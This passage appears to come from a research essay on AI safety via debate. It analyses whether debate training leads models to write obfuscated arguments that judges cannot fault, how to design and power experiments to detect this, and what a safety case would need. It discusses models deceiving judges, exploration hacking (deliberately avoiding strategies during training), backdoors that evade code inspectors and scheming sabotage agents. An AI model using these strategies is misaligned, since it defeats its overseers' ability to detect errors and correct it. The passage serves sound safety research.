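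The experimenter would mix this model's debates with ordinary ones and hide the labels from the analysts. If the analysts flag 45 of the model's 50 obfuscated arguments, they can roughly estimate how many they would miss elsewhere. The mix should also include debates from a model trained to bluff with capital letters and invented quotations, and the analysts shouldn't flag that model's arguments. If they do, the test is measuring dishonesty in general.

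Even with this control, the analysts might recognise only the kind of obfuscation they had practised on, and a model that learned to obfuscate by itself might do it differently from one that learned from examples. If direct training can't produce any obfuscated arguments, either the questions don't allow them or the model isn't capable enough to write them, and no one should expect ordinary debate training to do better.

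### How many debates?

Suppose a trained debater obfuscates in 2% of its debates. The chance that *n* transcripts contain no obfuscated argument is 0.98^*n*, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 149. A researcher therefore has to examine 149 transcripts for a 95% chance that at least one contains an obfuscated argument.

In practice, 149 is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the debates are independent and that the reader recognises the strategy whenever it appears. A reader who misses half the cases needs 299 transcripts. If all the debates concern the same ten questions, the sample may contain none of the questions on which the strategy works.

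Seeing the strategy once doesn't show that training caused it, since the untrained model may write such arguments too. If training raises the rate from 2% to 10%, the experimenter needs about 140 transcripts from before training and 140 from after it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rate rises only to 4%, the experimenter needs about 1,140 from each stage, or about 5,700 for five checkpoints. Reading all 5,700 would take more than 2,700 hours at 29 minutes each, the time the clinicians took over a medical answer.

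Software can do most of the sorting if the experimenter has a key for the individual steps. It can discard the debates in which the proposer's claim was true, the judge rejected the claim, or the critic named the flawed step. People then read only what remains. AISI notes that people who look through a stream of almost entirely harmless material find it hard to keep paying attention. Adding arguments from the deliberate obfuscator would also help with this, because readers would find something often enough to stay alert, and the experimenter could see when their attention slipped.

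### Who should judge?

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of verdicts, so a model will have to provide most of them. Models make some strange mistakes as judges. In one case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a program passed all ten of its tests, and both debaters correctly described how it worked. The judge overruled them on the mistaken grounds that one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, which the line directly above prevents. It then made up two contradictory accounts of what the program would do with the same input. Its instructions had told it to construct its own counterexample, and the researchers think this may have encouraged it to invent one.

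Mistakes like that are another reason to measure localisation against a key instead of relying on verdicts. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges, using debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. They divided 507 people among five conditions. Those who read a debate on the question and judged it on their own improved, as mentioned earlier, while those who heard from a single consultant did not (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that could be chance.

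The study supports the claim that people can learn something from a debate that a weak model can't, but it doesn't show that people make better judges. People were only 57.6% accurate after reading a debate, and GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than that before reading anything. That comparison isn't fair, though, because the researchers balanced the human sample so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data.

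It also provides little evidence about obfuscation. The debaters hadn't been trained to debate, each turn was limited to 100 words, and Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple, with no long chains of reasoning. A strategy that appears in 2% of debates would be very hard to notice when the judge is wrong in 42% of them.

Several judges may be better than one. In the same study, small groups whose votes were weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, compared with 45.8% before. Discussion among the participants did not improve this result. Among three copies of the same model, discussion could even reduce accuracy, because a lone judge with the right view gave it up more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong view did (17.7%). Judges in an obfuscation experiment should therefore probably vote separately.

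*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In some versions, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. These techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own.

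The real effect in a live debate might be smaller. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. They also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. Still, even a shift of four or five points would be larger than the effect an obfuscation study is meant to detect. The experimenter could reduce this shift by having a separate model rewrite both sides in the same plain style before judging, after checking that the rewriting leaves the flaw in place.

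A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post worried that debaters could exploit any systematic bias in their human judges. Irving agreed that this is a big issue and gave the example of automated safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise using scalable oversight. He noted that people like to believe a new safety scheme might work.

The most practical design is probably to train against a fixed model judge and have people judge the debates at each checkpoint. If the model accepts an argument that people reject, the proposer has most likely found a weakness in that model. If people also accept the argument and the critic can't find the flaw, obfuscation is a much better explanation.

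Those people would need more preparation than the participants in either 2026 study. Liu and colleagues recruited theirs online for a task of about 15 minutes, and each read a single debate after one practice round. In the 2020 project, several of the people whom Barnes and Christiano thank took part in many debates and helped think through the problems that came up. If five judges each heard 20 debates at each of five checkpoints, they would give 500 verdicts, nearly as many as Carro and colleagues collected from 507 people, and each judge would have heard 100 debates by the end.

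## Could obfuscation stay out of sight until models far outstrip their judges?

Suppose someone ran this experiment on today's models and found no obfuscated arguments. Anyone who still expected them could reply that the models weren't capable enough yet. That reply has four premises:

1. Training finds cheaper tricks first, so obfuscation appears only once judges resist those tricks.
2. It takes skill to build many plausible steps towards a false conclusion.
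3. Researchers test debate on questions with known answers, where opponents can often find the flaw or solve the problem afresh.
4. Researchers can label only the flaws that somebody can find, so the best-hidden ones never enter the count.

If all this is true, researchers could keep finding no obfuscation until models are far more capable than their judges, which is when developers would need debate most. But anyone could use the same argument to explain away any negative result, so it deserves some suspicion.

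### Do cheap tricks hold obfuscation back?

The published training runs mostly produced bluffing, verbosity and fake approval. While tricks like these win, a model gains little from anything more elaborate.

However, some judges may already resist simple tricks well enough. In the main debate runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer dropped most of its tricks and the judge's verdicts stayed stable. If simple tricks were the only thing holding obfuscation back, the proposer should have started to benefit from obfuscating at that point. Its accuracy leveled off below that of the model trained with an answer key, and the researchers can't explain why. Obfuscation could produce this plateau, but the judge's stable score counts against that explanation.

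Training can also reward simple tricks and obfuscation at the same time, although the premise treats them as alternatives. Suppose bluffing wins 60% of the debates in which the proposer is wrong. A proposer that also learned to choose sub-claims that are hard to check could still win some of the other 40%. Simple tricks would then slow the growth of obfuscation and make it harder to notice, but they wouldn't prevent it.

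### How much skill does it take?

To obfuscate, a model must be able to break a claim into relevant, plausible parts, which the small models in Guan and Hou's experiment could not do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, suggest how such a skill might depend on general ability. The skill stays flat until general ability passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling.

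They tested this by having language models write programs to play a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted shape and stopped rising once the models had found the perfect strategy. If obfuscation has a similar threshold, testing models below it would not show whether models above it obfuscate.

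Another of their games suggests that more capable models may not be much better at hiding flaws. One model inserted a backdoor into a program, and another inspected the code. The program still had to pass its ordinary tests but fail on an input the attacker chose. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. The backdoors were fairly simple, and people would often have spotted them, so this is limited evidence about hiding flaws in long arguments.

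Skill also helps the opponent. An obfuscated argument has to withstand criticism from an opponent as able as its author, so the outcome depends on whether models improve faster at hiding flaws than at finding them.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI studied a similar question in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained five language models of different strengths to summarise particular aspects of a text and to criticise summaries. The models learned by imitating people, without reinforcement learning, so they were never rewarded for winning an argument.

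Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which human readers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Some of that increase reflects better summaries. But even among summaries in which readers had found a flaw, those by stronger models were harder for the models to criticise.

The models' ability to criticise their own work improved even faster. A model criticising itself is a good stand-in for an equally able opponent, so this result is evidence against the idea that flaws naturally become harder to find as models improve. But the models had no incentive to hide anything. Saunders and colleagues write that they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental and don't know whether it would hold if both the author model and the critic model were trained with reinforcement learning.

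### Does a known answer make the flaw easy to find?

Experimenters need to know which answers are right, so they often choose questions that somebody has already solved. An opponent may also be able to solve them and compare its solution with the proposer's. UK AISI similarly worries that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, and that testing on them may therefore "systematically obscure failure modes".

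But an opponent that solves the problem itself learns only that the proposer is wrong. It still has to find the mistake or show the judge why its own solution is better. If the judge can't assess either solution, the opponent may be no better off than the critics in the 2020 physics debates, who also knew the right answer.

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between a model's ability to recognise flaws and its ability to explain them. The model wrote two answers, and the researchers chose between them using either its own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw or its written criticisms, with people judging how serious the criticisms were. If the estimates led to better choices, the model could probably detect problems that its criticisms didn't explain.

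For the summaries, the estimates did lead to better choices than the written criticisms, and the gap was about the same for weak and strong models. The researchers found a similar gap in a logic task where a model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A critic only needs to name one failing clause, which anyone can check. For addition and reading comprehension, the written criticisms led to better choices, perhaps because a program that knew the right answers checked them.

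A model can therefore recognise more flaws than it can explain, even when nobody has trained it to hide them. But the researchers suggest that part of this gap may arise because the model recognises a writer's style and knows that this writer's summaries tend to be poor, without having noticed any specific mistake.

Hard problems can have known answers too, because an experimenter can build one around a secret solution, as described earlier. This considerably weakens the premise, which describes the questions researchers have mostly used rather than a limit on what they could use.

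### What about flaws that nobody can label?

In the same OpenAI study, some writers deliberately put a hard-to-detect flaw in a summary and recorded what it was. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with criticisms from a model. If the researchers had relied on these people to label the flaws, they would have missed more than half.

The readers also found something to criticise in more of a model's ordinary summaries when they had help (78%) than when they worked alone (54%), although some of the additional criticisms were minor. A reader who finds no flaws in a summary without help may therefore have missed some.

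Experimenters can get around part of this problem by counting the flaws that nobody finds. Suppose experts have plenty of time to examine proofs of statements known to be false, 100 written before training and 100 written after. They find the error in 98 of the earlier proofs but only 85 of the later ones. Nobody can label the remaining 15, but experimenters should still report the increase from 2 undetected errors to 15. This method doesn't work for questions whose answers nobody knows, because a proof with no visible error might be correct.

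### Ordinary people managed it

People found the obfuscation strategy in 2020, which is the most serious objection to the idea that it would appear only once models far outstrip their judges. These people were good at arguing and knew some physics, but they had no superhuman ability. In the basic version, a debater keeps choosing plausible sub-claims of uncertain truth and doesn't need to understand the flaw in the argument. If people can do this for physics questions, a capable language model can probably do it for some questions too.

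Experimenters can also imitate a large gap in intelligence between debaters and judge by choosing a judge who lacks relevant knowledge or by giving the judge less time. A physics student judging a debate about economics may depend on the debaters nearly as much as anyone would depend on a superhuman economist. UK AISI describes a general version of this approach called sandwiching, in which a person works with a model and the experimenter compares their performance with that of someone more expert.

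But the type of weakness matters. When the Google DeepMind team weakened its judge, the judge also became easy to fool, and the critic learned to bluff. A better imitation would use a judge who can follow an argument carefully but doesn't know the subject, as Barnes and Christiano did.

Limiting the opponent is riskier. A critic weaker than the proposer will miss ordinary mistakes and may make training worse. In preliminary runs, the Google DeepMind team used critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer, and the results were no better than with no critic. An experimenter who wants flaws to be harder to find should limit both debaters equally, for example by denying both a calculator or the ability to run code.

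Even a careful imitation of supervising a superhuman model may leave something out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that its judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data. People supervising a superhuman model might encounter different kinds of failure. But developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the similarity would be realistic.

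### Does a wider gap help the liar?

Engels and colleagues also studied debates between models of different abilities. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. For each pair of models, one supplied the debaters and the other judged a three-round debate. They gave every model two more Elo ratings, one for its success as a judge and one for how often judges went wrong when it debated.

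On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, but debaters' ratings stayed flat. Results were similar for QuALITY and a set of logic questions. On a fourth dataset, both ratings were mostly flat. Debaters' ratings presumably didn't rise because a more capable model also argues better for the truth. They should have risen if greater ability mainly helped debaters defend false answers.

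The researchers then used these trends to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the best number of steps gave these results:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
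| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time in debate, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games. So although debate's estimate is much better than theirs, it means that oversight had almost stopped working at that gap. Since the debaters' ratings were flat, the problem seems to have been weak judges rather than debaters getting better at deception.

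This is weak evidence against obfuscation appearing late. The researchers told the models what role to play and didn't train them to win. Three rounds of debate also leave little room for a long chain of dependent steps, so an ability to obfuscate might have gone unnoticed.

### Which models have had debate training?

Published experiments have trained debaters that are modest by 2026 standards. Arnesen and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, Guan and Hou's largest model also had eight billion parameters, and Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B. The strongest was probably the Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which was well behind the leading models by the time the paper appeared in August 2026. Researchers have used stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, in debate experiments, but only by prompting them to debate, not by training them.

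Nobody has published a test of a leading model trained to win debates about problems at the limit of its ability, which is the case that matters most to the argument that obfuscation appears late. Competition mathematics may be a poor substitute because its problems have short answers and usually have fairly compact solutions. A leading model can attempt longer proofs, in which one false lemma could be much harder for its opponent or a human expert to find. If researchers trained such a model on debates about long proofs and still found no obfuscation, that would be much stronger evidence against the argument than anything available now.

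*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more hopeful about testing because it assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually. Developers could then test each generation of models and notice when an assumption starts to fail. On this view, obfuscation that appears late is manageable as long as the early cases are mild enough and someone is looking for them.

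That seems like a good reason to keep testing, but smooth progress in general ability doesn't guarantee smooth growth in one behaviour. In the counting game, for example, skill stays flat up to a threshold and then starts to rise. Reinforcement learning can also make a rare behaviour common within a single training run. The authors also think that AI could greatly speed up AI research, which would leave developers less time to react even if the changes between generations were small.

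Researchers could train several debaters of increasing ability with the same type of judge and the same amount of training. For each debater, they would measure the share of false arguments that an equally able critic recognises as wrong but can't fault at any particular step. If the share rises steadily with ability, it becomes more plausible that obfuscation would appear late, even if it is still rare in the most able debater tested. If the share stays flat across a wide range of ability, the case for late appearance is much weaker.

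### Perhaps obfuscation is just rare

Beth Barnes has suggested two other reasons why obfuscated arguments might seldom come up in practice. Neither depends on models being too weak.

The first is that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims. Barnes thinks it plausible that her 2020 recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. The recipe needs relevant sub-claims that neither debater can settle, but if someone understands a subject well, most relevant sub-claims may be connected to other things they know. An engineer who knows that a bridge design is unsafe may also know roughly why, and could reject any sub-claim that conflicts with that explanation, so a dishonest debater would run out of sub-claims that neither side can settle.

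Barnes also suggests that a compact, stable honest argument may usually exist for whatever the debaters know. The honest debater could then win by presenting that argument, without having to find the flaw in the liar's. She thinks the honest side in the 2020 physics debates may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If a force is estimated in three separate ways, for instance, one mistake won't invalidate all three estimates.

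There are clear exceptions, and Barnes mentions Paul Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model might learn to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated text. Its reasons for preferring one translation could be spread over millions of sentences, with no short argument that would persuade someone who speaks only one of the languages. Barnes doesn't know how common such cases are.

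These explanations imply that obfuscation should become rarer as debaters become more able, whereas late appearance implies that it should become more common. If obfuscated arguments are hard to construct because well-informed debaters know too much, more able debaters should produce fewer of them. If compact honest arguments usually exist, better debaters should find more of them. Both views can explain why experiments have found no clear cases so far, and a test on present models won't settle which is right unless it includes several levels of ability.

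If obfuscation is rare because honest arguments are usually compact, developers could focus on recognising the questions where they aren't. But if obfuscation appears only once models far outstrip their judges, a protocol that works for years could fail on the next model.

### What is a null result worth?

A null result is weak evidence against obfuscation unless the experiment would probably have detected it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that debate training produces obfuscated arguments, and runs a test that has a 10% chance of catching them if it does and never gives a false alarm. In 100 such cases, we would expect training to produce obfuscation in 50, and the test to miss it in 45 of those. The test would also find nothing in the 50 cases without obfuscation. After a null result, the probability that training produces obfuscation is therefore 45/95, or about 47%.

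More generally, if the test has probability *s* of catching the behaviour, a null result lowers the 50% to (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

| Chance of catching obfuscation if training produces it | Probability of obfuscation after a null result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

A 10% chance isn't especially pessimistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the questions leave room for obfuscation, a 40% chance that the model is capable enough to learn it, and a 50% chance that the analysts recognise it. The product is 10%. A control model that obfuscates on purpose could show that the questions are suitable and that analysts recognise 90% of cases. The overall chance would then rise to 36%, and a null result would lower the probability to 39%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether the model is capable enough to learn obfuscation.

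Repeating the experiment helps only if different runs can fail for different reasons. If ten independent tests each had a 10% chance of detecting obfuscation that was there, and all found nothing, the probability of obfuscation would fall from 50% to about 26%. But if the first test missed obfuscation because the model was too weak, nine more runs with the same model would probably miss it too.

Even an excellent test on current models can't rule out obfuscation that appears only in stronger ones. Suppose a researcher gives equal probability to three possibilities: training already produces obfuscation, it will do so only with much stronger models, or it never will. The researcher then runs a test that would catch present obfuscation 90% of the time, and it finds nothing. The probability of present obfuscation falls from 33% to about 5%, but the other two rise to about 48% each. It is still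 slightly more likely than not that training will produce obfuscation at some point.

This calculation doesn't support the hypothesis that obfuscation appears late, because the test hasn't made that any more likely relative to obfuscation never appearing. Anyone who wants to rely on the hypothesis needs independent evidence, such as a rising trend across models.

### What would a safety case need to know?

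Buhl and colleagues assume a slightly superhuman research agent whose tasks would take a human 5 to 15 days. They list whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted" as an open question, and note that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and simple debates with little recursion. A developer couldn't settle that question just by citing null results from weaker models on shorter tasks.

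The developer would need to know that the debate rules make obfuscation a losing strategy. Buhl and colleagues want to show this with a proof that the protocol gives roughly the same answers as a vastly more laborious process in which the debaters explore every argument and objection, and judges check every branch. They also need stability, the condition that limits prover-estimator debate. A proof would apply to models that don't exist yet, which is an advantage over experiments. UK AISI doubts that experiments on current models can provide enough assurance by themselves, and plans to combine them with theory.

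A proof about the best strategy would not show that training finds it. The safety case therefore needs evidence that training has come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. Training may stop at a worse strategy because the model never tried a better one. The model might also deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, a problem called exploration hacking. A model that can obfuscate might then show no sign of it during testing. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

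One suggested check is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence it wasn't holding anything back. But the reward would also barely fall if the proposer were already winning with obfuscated arguments, since extra training might not help the critic find the flaws. The developer would therefore need to measure localisation too.

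The answer also has to hold after release. In the sketch, developers keep training the agent on debate verdicts while it works, so that its behaviour doesn't drift. The authors acknowledge that this could also make it more capable. If obfuscation appears only above a certain level of ability, the agent might reach that level during deployment, after passing every earlier test. Developers would have to keep testing and decide in advance what result would make them stop.

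Finally, the developer needs to know how many errors obfuscation could add. The sketch allows some bad actions on the assumption that serious sabotage would take many. Suppose it takes at least 20, and the agent performs 1,000 actions before developers reset its environment. If each action has an independent 0.5% chance of being bad, the chance of 20 or more bad actions is less than one in a million. If obfuscation raises the error rate to 2%, that chance rises to slightly more than half. A scheming agent could do more damage than this, because it wouldn't make its errors at random.
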